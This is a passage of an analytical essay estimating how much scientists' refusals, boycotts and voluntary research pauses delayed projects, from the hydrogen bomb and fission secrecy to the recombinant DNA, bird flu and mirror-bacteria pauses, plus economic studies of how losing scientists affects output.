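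Bethe conceded that people were perhaps the scarcest resource just after the war. The theoretical division fell from 35 senior staff in 1945 to eight in 1946, and had recovered only to 14 by 1948. Fitzpatrick treats this shortage as one of the project's main problems, alongside computing and tritium. But few of those who left did so in protest. Most wanted to go back to teaching and to research they could discuss openly. A housing shortage also made Bradbury reluctant to hire more staff in February 1948, and he suggested using a computer instead.

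The professors who left Los Alamos also trained new physicists. Bethe thought that the laboratory could expand after 1948 only because the universities had produced so many of them since the war. These recruits therefore made up for some of the labour that Los Alamos lost when the professors left in 1946.

All this makes Teller's estimate of a four-year delay very hard to believe. To test a hydrogen bomb in late 1948, Los Alamos would have needed a design nobody had thought of, computers that didn't yet exist and a better understanding of its own atomic bombs. More staff in 1946 might have brought that understanding sooner, but could have done little about the computers.

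Bethe's case is weaker on the invention itself. He called it largely accidental and thought that harder work would probably not have brought it sooner. The laboratory happened to choose a mechanism for a test planned for 1951 in which radiation compressed the fuel as well as heating it. Ulam thought of using one bomb to compress material while he was trying to improve ordinary atomic bombs. Teller then saw what extreme compression could do for fusion. But these people were working full time on bombs, the idea came about a year after Truman ordered the effort, and Bethe found it remarkable that it had come so soon. If intensive work made such accidents more likely, a few more first-rate theorists might have raised the chances further.

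### How many months refusal cost

Suppose that the physicists who stayed away would have added a third to the useful theoretical work at Los Alamos between Truman's decision and the Teller-Ulam report. The laboratory then had a quarter less labour during those 13 months than it could have had. If progress responds to labour as in the earlier worked example, the laboratory lost about seven weeks. This estimate assumes that every absentee refused on principle, although some stayed away for other reasons. It also assumes that faster work on a failed design would have brought the successful one closer.

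The delay after March 1951 has a firmer limit. Teller, the most impatient person on the project, wanted the test four to six months before its actual date of November 1952. Bethe thought a test that early would have failed, because in March 1952 the designers found a problem that forced a major redesign, which they finished only just in time. A bigger team might have found the problem earlier. But by then Bethe and other holdouts were helping, so refusal can explain little of any remaining staff shortage.

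This evidence best fits a delay of zero to three months. A six-month delay is plausible only if one of the absent theorists would have thought of the new design early. The records don't show any particular calculation stopping because someone refused to do it.

Teller's behaviour shows that even a leading figure could be replaced. In September 1951 Los Alamos urged him to direct the theoretical work on the Mike hydrogen device. He disagreed with the laboratory about the test date and the people in charge, and left. The device exploded on schedule without him. He had also declined work in 1944, when Bethe wanted him to run the detailed calculations for the plutonium bomb. Bethe brought in British physicists partly to fill the gap, and one of them was the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs. The calculations got done, but Fuchs did more harm to the project's secrecy than leaving the post empty could have.

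Before the invention, however, Teller and Ulam were probably much harder to replace. Bethe thought that the calculations of 1950 would have led nearly any other scientist to give up. If either had refused in 1949, the delay might have been far longer than the one all the actual refusers caused. But Teller persisted because he wanted the weapon so much, and Ulam had no moral doubts about the work. Ulam thought it conceited to assume that something could not be done if you would not do it. The willingness that kept both men working on an apparently hopeless problem also made them unlikely to refuse.

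A government decision could have delayed the bomb by much more. York, a physicist who had been the first director of the Livermore laboratory, estimated what might have happened if Truman had followed his advisers' advice. He assumed that the United States would have started a crash programme after the Soviet test of August 1953, which was partly a fusion explosion, and would have tested its first hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. That is 34 to 41 months after the actual test, Mike. York thought the Soviet bomb of November 1955 would probably have come later too, because Soviet physicists would not have known from Mike that a better design existed. He made the argument at greater length in his book *The Advisors* (1976). His dates are guesses, but they suggest that the advisers could have delayed the bomb by about three years if they had persuaded Truman, compared with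 perhaps three months from all the physicists who withheld their labour.

### Refusers whom the state could punish

The American government did not punish Bethe for refusing, and Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was equally free to refuse. In January 1947 *The Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter to a scientist at an aircraft company who had asked for a copy of a wartime report to use in work on guided missiles. Wiener refused to send it and said that he would publish nothing more that might do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists. But he admitted that he could only protest "pro forma" about his past work, since the man could get the report elsewhere. The report's mathematics came out as a book in 1949. No missile project is known to have been delayed by Wiener's refusal, though what he would have contributed to missile guidance after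 1947 is unknown. The refusal's clearest influence was on later debates about what scientists owe the public.

The Soviet Union could punish people far more severely for refusing to cooperate. In August 1945 Stalin put the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa on the committee that ran the atomic bomb project under Lavrentiy Beria, who also oversaw the secret police. Kapitsa wrote to Stalin that autumn and asked to leave, complaining that Beria did not understand science and that the project was copying the Americans too closely. His letters are mostly about management and method, though people have often described his request as a refusal on grounds of conscience. Stalin released him from the project and in 1946 took away his institute. Kapitsa spent years working in a laboratory at his country house.

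Kapitsa's removal helped the project in one respect, because his successor, Anatoly Aleksandrov, turned the institute towards atomic work. Its leading theorist, Lev Landau, led calculations for the bombs. Landau disliked the task and gave it up after Stalin died in 1953, when refusing had become safer. The project still reached its first test in four years. Kapitsa had wanted an original design, which might have made the project cheaper or quicker, or slowed it if the design had failed.

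Iraq had far fewer specialists who could replace those who refused. Its security services arrested Hussain al-Shahristani, a senior nuclear scientist, in December 1979 and tortured him. By his own account, he refused to work on a bomb in return for his freedom. He stayed in prison until he escaped during the Gulf War of 1991. His colleague Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist trained in Britain, protested at the arrest, and the regime detained him as well. Jafar was free by late 1981 and later led the secret effort to enrich uranium.

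The regime's response to al-Shahristani's refusal also deprived it of Jafar's work for well over a year. That loss may have mattered little, because Iraq's main enrichment effort began only after Israel bombed the Iraqi reactor in June 1981. The programme had so many other difficulties that nobody can say how much al-Shahristani's refusal added to the delay. Jafar's case shows that a state can sometimes recruit a refuser's friend as the replacement.

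### Refusers in countries that had not decided

In France, the head of the atomic programme was also the leading opponent of a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who had insisted on publishing his fission results in 1939, became the first high commissioner of the French atomic energy commission after the war. He was a communist and said publicly that scientists like him would never help prepare a war against the Soviet Union. The government dismissed him in April 1950. The commission later dropped other communists, including his wife Irène.

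Joliot-Curie was probably not the main obstacle to a French bomb, since work on one did not begin soon after he left. His scientific successor, Francis Perrin, also opposed a bomb, and no government authorised even secret preparations until the end of 1954. The formal order for a test came in 1958, and France tested its first bomb in February 1960. France had also produced only tiny amounts of plutonium by 1950 and had to build larger reactors first. Joliot-Curie's opposition may have helped to keep weapons off the agenda while he was in charge, though no French government of those years had asked him for a bomb.

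In April 1957 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, described tactical nuclear weapons as little more than a further development of artillery. A week later, eighteen of the country's nuclear scientists replied publicly with the Göttingen Manifesto. They urged West Germany to give up nuclear weapons of every kind, and declared that none of them would take part in making, testing or using one. The signatories included Max Born, Otto Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, and six of them had been held at Farm Hall in 1945.

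The manifesto had little immediate effect on policy. Adenauer met some of the signatories within days, and won an absolute majority that September. In March 1958 parliament voted to equip the army with weapons that could carry nuclear warheads, though the warheads stayed in American custody. But the manifesto encouraged a large protest movement that spring, and it may have made a German bomb harder for any later government to propose.

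West Germany had other strong reasons not to build its own nuclear weapons. In 1954, as a condition of rearming and joining NATO, it promised its allies not to manufacture them on its territory. Breaking that promise would have endangered the American protection it depended on and alarmed France and the Soviet Union. The physicists had not closed off the possibility, because after their manifesto the defence ministry discussed joint nuclear work with France and Italy in 1957 and 1958. Charles de Gaulle ended those talks when he returned to power.

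The eighteen might still have caused a long delay if the West German government had ordered a bomb. The Allies had restricted German nuclear research until 1955, and the country had few experienced specialists other than the signatories and their students. The United States could hire dozens of young theorists in 1950, whereas West Germany would have had to train them under professors who had publicly refused the work. The government never gave the order, so it is unknown whether the professors would have kept their word or how long it would have taken to build a bomb without them.

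## When groups of scientists agreed to hold back

The physicists who signed the Göttingen Manifesto never had to act on their promise, but other groups of scientists have had to stop work or withhold results. An agreement to hold back can deprive a project of its staff and of the people who could replace them, but only if the scientists keep to it. Anyone who continues while the others wait may get the discovery, the grant or the patent.

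### Szilard's attempts to keep fission secret

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about atomic bombs since 1933, when he realised that neutrons might set off a chain reaction. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and found secrecy alien. In January 1939 Szilard heard about the discovery of fission, which made a chain reaction much more plausible. It now depended on whether a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to split others.

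Szilard, then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep work on this question secret. Szilard recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%, and Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. In March, after Columbia's physicists had detected the neutrons, Fermi still wanted to publish but agreed to follow the majority. Columbia asked the *Physical Review* to delay the physicists' papers.

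Weart (1976) reports in *Scientists with a secret* that within weeks Szilard and his friends had promises of support for the agreement from a rival group in Washington, the editor of the *Physical Review* and two leading British physicists. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, though he doubted it would work. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris was the main one that had not yet joined. His team believed that laboratories everywhere were racing to measure the neutrons, but Weart found that only Columbia was doing a similar experiment at the time. Soviet physicists in Leningrad made a comparable measurement that spring.

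Joliot-Curie had never agreed to keep quiet. His team had already reported in March that fission released neutrons. When Szilard's friends cabled him to ask for a delay, he replied that he would publish. He disliked secrecy, wanted credit that would help him raise money for nuclear power, and doubted that everyone would honour a pact promoted, as far as he knew, by two refugees. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded him. Fermi had written to him in February about his own fission work but not mentioned secrecy.

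The French and the Americans also gave up partly because they thought the secret was already out. The French had read a news report that wrongly credited the Washington group with their discovery. At Columbia, Rabi found that a physicist in Illinois knew about the neutron results and took this as a sign that they had spread, but Szilard had told the man about them in confidence. Columbia's papers appeared on 15 April, about a month after the physicists submitted them.

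A week later Joliot-Curie's team published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and three German physicists wrote to ministries in Berlin. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Katja Grace's case study of Szilard concluded that this publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. But the publication probably brought those programmes forward by months at most, because others were close to the same measurement and war was about to give every government a reason to look for new weapons.

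Szilard tried again in 1940. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing on fission when war broke out, but Americans had not. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor and used it to pressure Washington, proposing to publish it unless the government asked him not to and was willing to act. He also persuaded a student of Fermi's to hold back a doctoral thesis, and the Princeton physicist Louis Turner to hold back a paper predicting that reactors could make a new fissionable element, later named plutonium.

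In June two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection with bombs, published the first step towards making plutonium. Protests over the paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, persuade journal editors to send all papers on fission to a committee he chaired. Breit told the editors he expected the papers to be published eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government order. Much of what it withheld stayed secret throughout the war. Researchers at Berkeley discovered plutonium that December, and the details did not appear until after the war, as Bernstein notes in *Secrets*.

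### The graphite measurement

The best-known result that Szilard helped to keep secret was Fermi's measurement of neutron absorption in graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were graphite and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that graphite absorbed very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. But he kept it secret after George Pegram, the head of the department, also asked him to.

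In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured neutron absorption in graphite in Heidelberg and got a much higher figure than Fermi had. Germany pursued heavy water instead and never had enough. Weart thought publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. If so, withholding it delayed the German reactor by years.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this. They reread the German reports and recalculated the measurements with modern data. Physicists express absorption in millibarns, and a higher number means more neutrons are lost. Fermi's figure for carbon was 3.0 and Bothe's was 7.5, give or take 1. A German theorist had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8. The modern value for these conditions is about 3.2, so Fermi was nearly right, but Park and colleagues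 think errors in his method hid the effect of impurities in his graphite.

Bothe's graphite, the purest that German industry made in quantity, contained about seven atoms of boron per million, and boron absorbs neutrons very strongly. Werner Heisenberg was wrong when he later blamed air between Bothe's blocks, because even 1% of air would have more than doubled the absorption. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, reported the boron within months. The army also acknowledged it in its review of February 1942, but concluded that purer carbon was "practically impossible" to produce. German officials therefore gave up graphite even though they knew roughly what was wrong with it.

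The Americans were lucky that an oil company in Pennsylvania produced their raw material, coke (the solid left after heating oil or coal), with unusually little boron. Germany had imported American petroleum coke until January 1940, and by 1942 it was short of coke even for steel. Its physicists also had good reason to prefer heavy water, which they calculated gave ten times as much neutron multiplication for the same mass of uranium.

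One objection to this account is that American manufacturers had also dismissed the problem. One of them told Szilard in early 1941 that boron-free graphite would take more research than it wanted to do. A year later, after the project's scientists obtained the highest wartime priority, the same firm produced what they needed. If Germany's army had read in 1940 that graphite worked, it might have pushed its own industry harder. But the army wanted weapons quickly, and the United States planned to use 250 tons of purified graphite for its first reactor, so a comparable German effort is hard to imagine. If the graphite result had been published, Bothe would have known to look for impurities a few months before Hanle found them. Grace similarly concluded that secrecy probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have made much difference.

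Secrecy also hindered the Allies. French physicists who fled to Britain in 1940 were committed to heavy water, and the British followed their lead instead of trying graphite. In America, officials forbade the chemist Harold Urey to discuss separating uranium-235 with Fermi and Szilard. Szilard believed this was why no American physicist could tell the government that a bomb was feasible until British colleagues did. Silence can also reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

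### Why one defector can be enough

A ban on publishing a result fails completely as soon as one group publishes it, because everyone can read the paper. If each of twenty groups has a 95% chance of keeping a result secret for a year, the chance that all of them do is 36%. With two groups, it is 90%. Joliot-Curie's paper of April 1939 made it pointless for the Columbia group to withhold its results, however many other laboratories had promised to do the same.

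A labour boycott weakens more gradually. In the earlier model of independent teams, each team working alone would need ten years on average to solve a problem, and ten teams would together solve it in about a year. If nine stop and one carries on, the expected delay is still nine years. If two carry on, the delay falls to four years, and if five do, it is one year. The real delay would be shorter if the teams that carried on attracted the money and staff that the others had given up.

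Publication bans are less fragile when they cover many results, since a leak reveals only what is in the leaked paper. The Berkeley physicists published one step towards plutonium in 1940, but Turner's paper stayed secret. However, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker soon had much the same idea as Turner, and in July 1940 he told the German army that a uranium reactor could produce a new explosive element.

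A group that withholds its results can also put scientists who keep publishing at a disadvantage. After the first French paper appeared, Szilard still wanted Columbia to withhold its results. He argued that the Americans would then know Joliot-Curie's results while Joliot-Curie would not know theirs, and that this would force Joliot-Curie to agree to secrecy. This would work only if the Americans were likely to discover more than Joliot-Curie, and Fermi did not accept the argument.

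### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to test whether genes from a monkey virus that can cause tumours would work in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. He called off the experiment because colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might infect people. But other laboratories soon had easier methods for joining DNA, so his decision alone could not stop similar work.

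In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to other DNA. They urged caution, but not a halt, on a third kind, which transferred random pieces of animal DNA into bacteria. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, writes that the closest precedent the group knew of was the physicists' agreement of 1940.

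Dozens of groups could probably have done the experiments, and the signatories expected the new methods to attract more groups. Nobody is known to have broken the pause, which the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes as "universally observed". Institutions helped enforce the pause. In Britain, where two people had died in 1973 after smallpox escaped from a London laboratory, the Medical Research Council in effect banned the experiments Berg's group had listed. One company shipped its DNA-cutting enzymes with a notice forbidding customers to use them for the paused experiments.

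The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with provisional rules that were stricter for experiments with greater possible danger. The rules still barred the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the American research, announced formal guidelines in June 1976 and published them in July. Researchers who broke them could lose their grants.

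The length of the delay therefore depended on the experiment. Low-risk work in the paused categories could resume after seven months if the laboratory had suitable facilities. Some researchers waited 23 months for the formal guidelines, and some work with tumour viruses remained tightly restricted until the NIH relaxed the rules in January 1979, four and a half years after the letter. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH's advisory committee and thought the caution worthwhile, estimated that Asilomar and the committee together set recombinant DNA research back by at most two or three years. His estimate appears in his foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time. Most of the delay came from the rules rather than the pause.

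Fredrickson wrote that the rules limited experiments so severely that it became harder to find out what the real risks were. Later experience suggested that the risks were small.

In the race to clone the insulin gene, following an NIH rule delayed one determined laboratory by only two or three months. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* describes how Axel Ullrich, at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat gene in early 1977 using a carrier that the NIH had approved provisionally but not yet certified. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and repeated the work with a different carrier, which was certified on 18 April. His superiors announced the result on 23 May and did not mention the breach.

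Harvard's team lost more time. The city of Cambridge, where Harvard is based, imposed its own three-month moratorium on some of the research in July 1976. The city council extended it by another three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, and lifted it early in 1977. In August 1978 the new company Genentech produced human insulin in bacteria. Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin* explains that Genentech had built the gene from chemicals, whereas Harvard was working with cloned genes and faced stricter rules. The restrictions may have affected who made human insulin first more than they delayed its production.

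### The boycott of Star Wars research

The next large agreement was to refuse funding for missile defence research. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The proposal became the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that critics called Star Wars. *Discursive Choices* (Slayton, 2007) describes how scientists campaigned against it through a nationwide boycott of its research funds, moving between technical and political arguments.

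Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started the pledge in 1985. Signatories promised not to seek or accept money from the programme. By May 1986, about 3,700 professors and senior researchers had signed, and about 2,800 graduate students and junior researchers. The signatories included more than half the faculty of the country's twenty leading physics departments.

However, many other people could do the work. The programme spent most of its money at weapons laboratories and aerospace companies, and universities received only a few per cent. The programme's office still reported thousands of funding applications from universities, far more than it could fund. There is no good evidence that the boycott left any university money unspent. If universities had been due to do 5% of the research, but half of their researchers refused and nobody took their place, the programme would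 have lost less than five days a year, assuming progress responded to labour as in the earlier worked example.

David Parnas, a leading software engineer, resigned from an advisory panel on the programme's computing in June 1985. He argued that nobody could ever trust the software because nobody could test it under the conditions of a real attack. The panel continued without him and reported in December that the software was feasible if the system had a less centralised design. Parnas's papers had far more influence outside the panel, where they made software one of the main objections to the whole plan.

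The boycott's organisers also wanted to influence Congress, which gave the programme about $2.75 billion of the $3.7 billion Reagan had requested for 1986. The signatures may have made the cut easier to defend, but Congress was also under pressure to reduce the budget deficit, and many members already doubted the plan. The programme continued until 1993, when the government renamed it and reduced its aims. It never produced the defence Reagan had described, mainly because the technical problems were so hard.

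### The pause on bird flu experiments

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The original virus rarely passed between people but had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. On 20 January 2012, after a public outcry, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop such transmission experiments for 60 days.

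Few other laboratories had both the skill and the secure facilities for the work, and the leaders of most of them had probably signed. No signatory is known to have broken the agreement. The pause lasted just over a year, about six times as long as planned, because governments needed more time to decide on safety rules. The researchers ended it on 23 January 2013 in countries that had settled their rules. Researchers in the United States, and those elsewhere with American funding, had to wait until the US government issued its rules the following month.

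These researchers stopped their experiments but still published their results. An American advisory board had asked both teams to leave out details that might help someone repeat the work, but it later withdrew the request for Kawaoka's paper and, by a majority, for the main results of Fouchier's. The papers appeared in May and June 2012, during the pause, so anyone outside the agreement could read how to continue the work. Nobody is known to have overtaken the signatories, which suggests that few others were able or willing to.

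In October 2014 the US government stopped funding a wider range of experiments that might make influenza and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous. Most researchers did not volunteer for this pause, and some objected strongly. The government resumed funding in December 2017, so the pause lasted about three times as long as the earlier voluntary one.

### The halt to work on mirror-image bacteria

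Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses one form for its proteins and the opposite form for its DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and other predators that limit bacterial populations might be unable to attack it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists asked researchers not to create the bacteria, and funders not to support attempts to do so, unless there was strong evidence that the bacteria would be safe. Some of the signatories had worked towards mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up that research. The group did not ask chemists to stop making individual mirror-image molecules,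 which may be useful as drugs.

When the scientists issued their warning, nobody could make a mirror bacterium, and they thought it would take at least a decade. In 2026 the halt was still voluntary, and nobody was publicly known to have broken it. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* uses it as the model for a conditional pledge by AI staff. But two years without a mirror bacterium don't show that the halt caused a delay, because nobody expected one before the mid-2030s. Research on artificial cells and mirror-image molecules also continues, so anyone who resumed the work later would have better tools and could make up some of the lost time.

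### What the lasting stops had in common

| Agreement | Who could do the work | Money at stake | Role of funders and regulators | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939 | A few groups | Hopes of nuclear power | None | About a month |
| Fission results, from 1940 | A few American groups, plus rivals abroad | Little private money | Editors enforced it, then the government | Until the end of the war for many results |
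| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Probably dozens of groups | Little at first | Funders backed it and then set rules | Seven months, followed by restrictions |
| Star Wars research, 1985 | Thousands of researchers | Billions of dollars | The government was paying for the work | No general stop |
| Bird flu transmission, 2012 | A few laboratories | Little | Governments set conditions for restarting | A year |
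| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Nobody yet | Little | Signatories asked funders to refuse support | Since December 2024 |

In 1939, physicists failed to agree to hold back even though few groups could do the work. A year later, many of the same American physicists did withhold their results, after war had made the danger obvious and Breit had given editors a single procedure to follow. The recombinant DNA pause held even though more groups could have broken it, probably because most American researchers depended on the same funders and could have lost their grants by breaking it. Shared funders may therefore help an agreement hold when more groups are able to break it. But these conditions tended to occur together, and six agreements are too few to separate their effects.

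Commercial interest was also beginning to matter during the recombinant DNA pause. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) recounts that Stanford applied for a patent on gene cloning in November 1974. The application did not break the pause, and nobody was selling anything yet. The summary statement of the *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) noted that the techniques had no practical applications yet. A pause two or three years later would have had to include companies such as Genentech, which did not depend on NIH grants.

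Private money can keep research going when the government does not fund it, as happened with work on human embryos. From 1980 the US government had no board to approve research on in vitro fertilisation, so it could not fund any. Cook-Deegan reports that private centres carried on with money from patients' fees and donations. Without funding the research, the government lost its main means of controlling it, or even of finding out what the centres were doing.

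## What research loses when scientists are lost for other reasons

Researchers often refuse because of how a project is going, so if the project later falls behind, the delay and their departure may have the same cause. Comparing it with a project that nobody left doesn't show whether the departures caused the delay, because that other project was probably better run from the start.

Economists get around this problem by studying deaths and dismissals that happen regardless of how the research is going, such as a fatal heart attack or a law that bans people with Jewish grandparents from university posts. The later output of similar scientists or departments that suffered no such loss gives a fair idea of what would have happened without it. Refusals rarely allow this kind of comparison.

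### Dismissed scientists and bombed laboratories

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law expelling Jews and political opponents from public service, including universities. It extended the law to Austria in 1938. By 1940 German and Austrian universities had lost 15% of their physicists, 14% of their chemists and 19% of their mathematicians. The losses were uneven. Heidelberg lost 60% of its mathematicians and almost 10% of its chemists, but no physicists.

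Allied bombing later destroyed some university buildings and spared others. The Allies never listed universities as targets, and their bombers could not aim well enough to hit a chosen department. Which scientists lost their laboratories was therefore largely a matter of chance.

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used both events to compare the loss of people with the loss of buildings. The data cover 105 departments of physics, chemistry and mathematics at seven dates between 1926 and 1980 (Waldinger 2012, an earlier version of the paper). Waldinger counted the articles that each department's members published in leading journals around each date, then compared the change in output at departments that lost many scientists or buildings with the change at departments that lost few or none.

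Losing 10% of its scientists, or about one person in an average department, cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings cut output by 0.05. A standard deviation measures how much departments' output varies. If output follows a bell curve, a department in the middle of a ranking of 100 would fall about eight places after losing the scientists and about two after losing the buildings.

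The bombed departments had caught up by 1961, soon after most universities finished rebuilding. The departments that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, almost fifty years after the first dismissals.

This does not mean that people always matter more than equipment. Rebuilding a tenth of a laboratory may cost much more or much less than replacing one professor, and a university department in the 1940s needed far less equipment than an atomic bomb project, which depended on whole factories. The bombing estimate is also less reliable than the estimate for lost scientists, because the departments that were later bombed had been gaining on the rest during the 1930s.

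In the 2012 version, losing a scientist from the top 5% lowered a department's long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, compared with about 0.2 for losing any scientist. Losing a top scientist would drop the middle department in the ranking of 100 by at least 25 places. Waldinger traced the lasting damage mainly to recruitment. Good scientists attract other good scientists, so a department that had lost its best people made weaker appointments for decades. In the formula for a single departure, the replacement's productivity, q, would stay low, and so would the next replacement's.

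Waldinger estimated that, because of the dismissals, the affected departments had lost 9,576 articles in leading journals by 1980, about a third of their output and about nine times the loss from bombing. Germany and Austria as a whole may have lost less. If a talented young physicist chose Munich because Göttingen had lost its leading physicists, the method counts the whole gap between the two departments as damage, including Munich's gain. The world lost less still, because most of the dismissed scientists, including Hans Bethe, found posts abroad.

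### The colleagues who stayed

If a scientist's skill is hard to replace, losing that scientist should also reduce colleagues' output. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, tested this using records from 1925 to 1938 on physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their jobs in Germany. Those whose departments had lost many people did no worse than those whose departments had lost nobody, and even the loss of outstanding colleagues made no difference to their output.

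A 2009 working paper of the same title reports the same result for colleagues in the same specialism, such as two theoretical physicists in one department. But it reports that losing a coauthor of average quality made scientists less productive, by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Many of these coauthors worked at different universities. The effect appeared only if the two had published together in the previous four years. The published article's abstract mentions only the finding about local colleagues, so the coauthor figures deserve less weight. According to the abstract of another version of *Peer Effects in Science*, the quality of a department's staff did matter a great deal to its doctoral students.

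The dismissals therefore give the scarce-skill view mixed support. As that view predicts, universities could not fill most of the vacant posts immediately, and the departments' losses continued long after they had hired successors. But the work of other professors in the same departments did not suffer. Most of them ran their own research and did not depend on a colleague's tacit knowledge. Members of a weapons design team depend on one another much more, so losing a colleague could harm their work as it harmed the coauthors' work.

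### The collaborators of scientists who died

Coauthors' research also suffers when a leading scientist dies. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang 2008; journal version 2010) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still doing research, at an average age of 57. It followed 5,267 of their coauthors and matched nearly all of them with similar scientists whose eminent coauthor was still alive.

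After the death, the coauthors' output fell by 5% to 8%, with articles in frequently cited journals given more weight to adjust for quality. The decline grew over three or four years and showed no sign of reversing. Azoulay and colleagues suggested that coauthors could draw on the star's last ideas for a while, and that many did not feel the loss until they next had to apply for a grant.

The coauthors did not recover, whereas a team that has lost a member with a special skill should recover once it finds someone else with that skill. Most of the coauthors had not published with the star for years, and those who had worked with the star most closely or most recently did not lose significantly more than the others. The star's connections to the panels that award research grants did not matter either. Coauthors lost more if they worked on topics close to the star's, or if other scientists cited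 the star heavily. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas. *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* fits this reading, since it reports that coauthors' networks developed in the same way whether or not the star had died.

The average star had 47 coauthors, so a 5% fall in each one's output equals losing the entire output of more than two of them. The stars had published about 1.6 times as many articles as the average coauthor, so their deaths may have reduced output more through their coauthors than through the articles they would have written themselves. If the same were true of a weapons project, the earlier worked example would leave out more than half of the output lost with a star, because it counts only the leaver's own labour.

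### How a field keeps moving

When a star scientist dies, however, people in the field outside the scientist's circle may do more. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied this using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists between 1975 and 2003. For each of a star's recent articles, they used a program to find other articles on almost the same subject, and treated each set as a small subfield. They compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with about 31,000 similar ones whose star was still alive.

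After the star's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer articles in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had previously written only about 11 of every 100 articles that did not have the star as an author. For every 100 such articles before the death, collaborators wrote about two fewer afterward and other scientists wrote nearly eight more. A field can therefore lose much of one team's output and continue to produce research. The total rose by an estimated 5.2%, but the margin of error includes no change. That total excludes the star's own articles, so a subfield's full output may have fallen.

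Most of the extra articles came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its main questions but brought newer ideas from elsewhere. The number of outsiders' articles that ranked in the top 1% by citations rose by 38%.

Azoulay and colleagues think that these outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. More of them entered the subfield when the star who died had been especially eminent. The stars do not seem to have kept outsiders out by controlling money or journals, since only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on a grant panel and only three had edited a journal. But outsiders did seem to hold back when the star's collaborators sat on grant panels or received much of the subfield's funding.

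The newcomers did not publish more in total. They wrote these articles in place of work they would have done in other subfields, so science as a whole did not make up the loss. But a government that badly wants one technology may not mind if other research suffers, and for that technology the result supports the view that other people take over a refuser's work.

Outsiders can take over a field only if they can enter it. The life scientists could read the published articles and apply for the same grants as anyone else, whereas nobody can work in a secret weapons laboratory until it hires and clears them. Azoulay and colleagues also expected insiders to take over more often in fields that need costly, specialised equipment, and did not know whether their results would apply to industrial research. They checked subfields that relied on clinical trials, which need a large organisation, and found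 effects of similar size, but only a tenth of the subfields relied on such trials, too few for a firm conclusion.

### From fewer papers to a later technology

A fall in the number of papers does not translate directly into months of delay. A chemist who loses a coauthor can switch to an easier problem and keep publishing, so the count will show little or no loss. Publication figures would understate the delay to a weapons project, which cannot leave out the detonator when the person who understood it has gone. They could also overstate the delay, because a project manager would immediately reassign the missing person's work, whereas no one assigns a dead professor's unfinished questions to a colleague.

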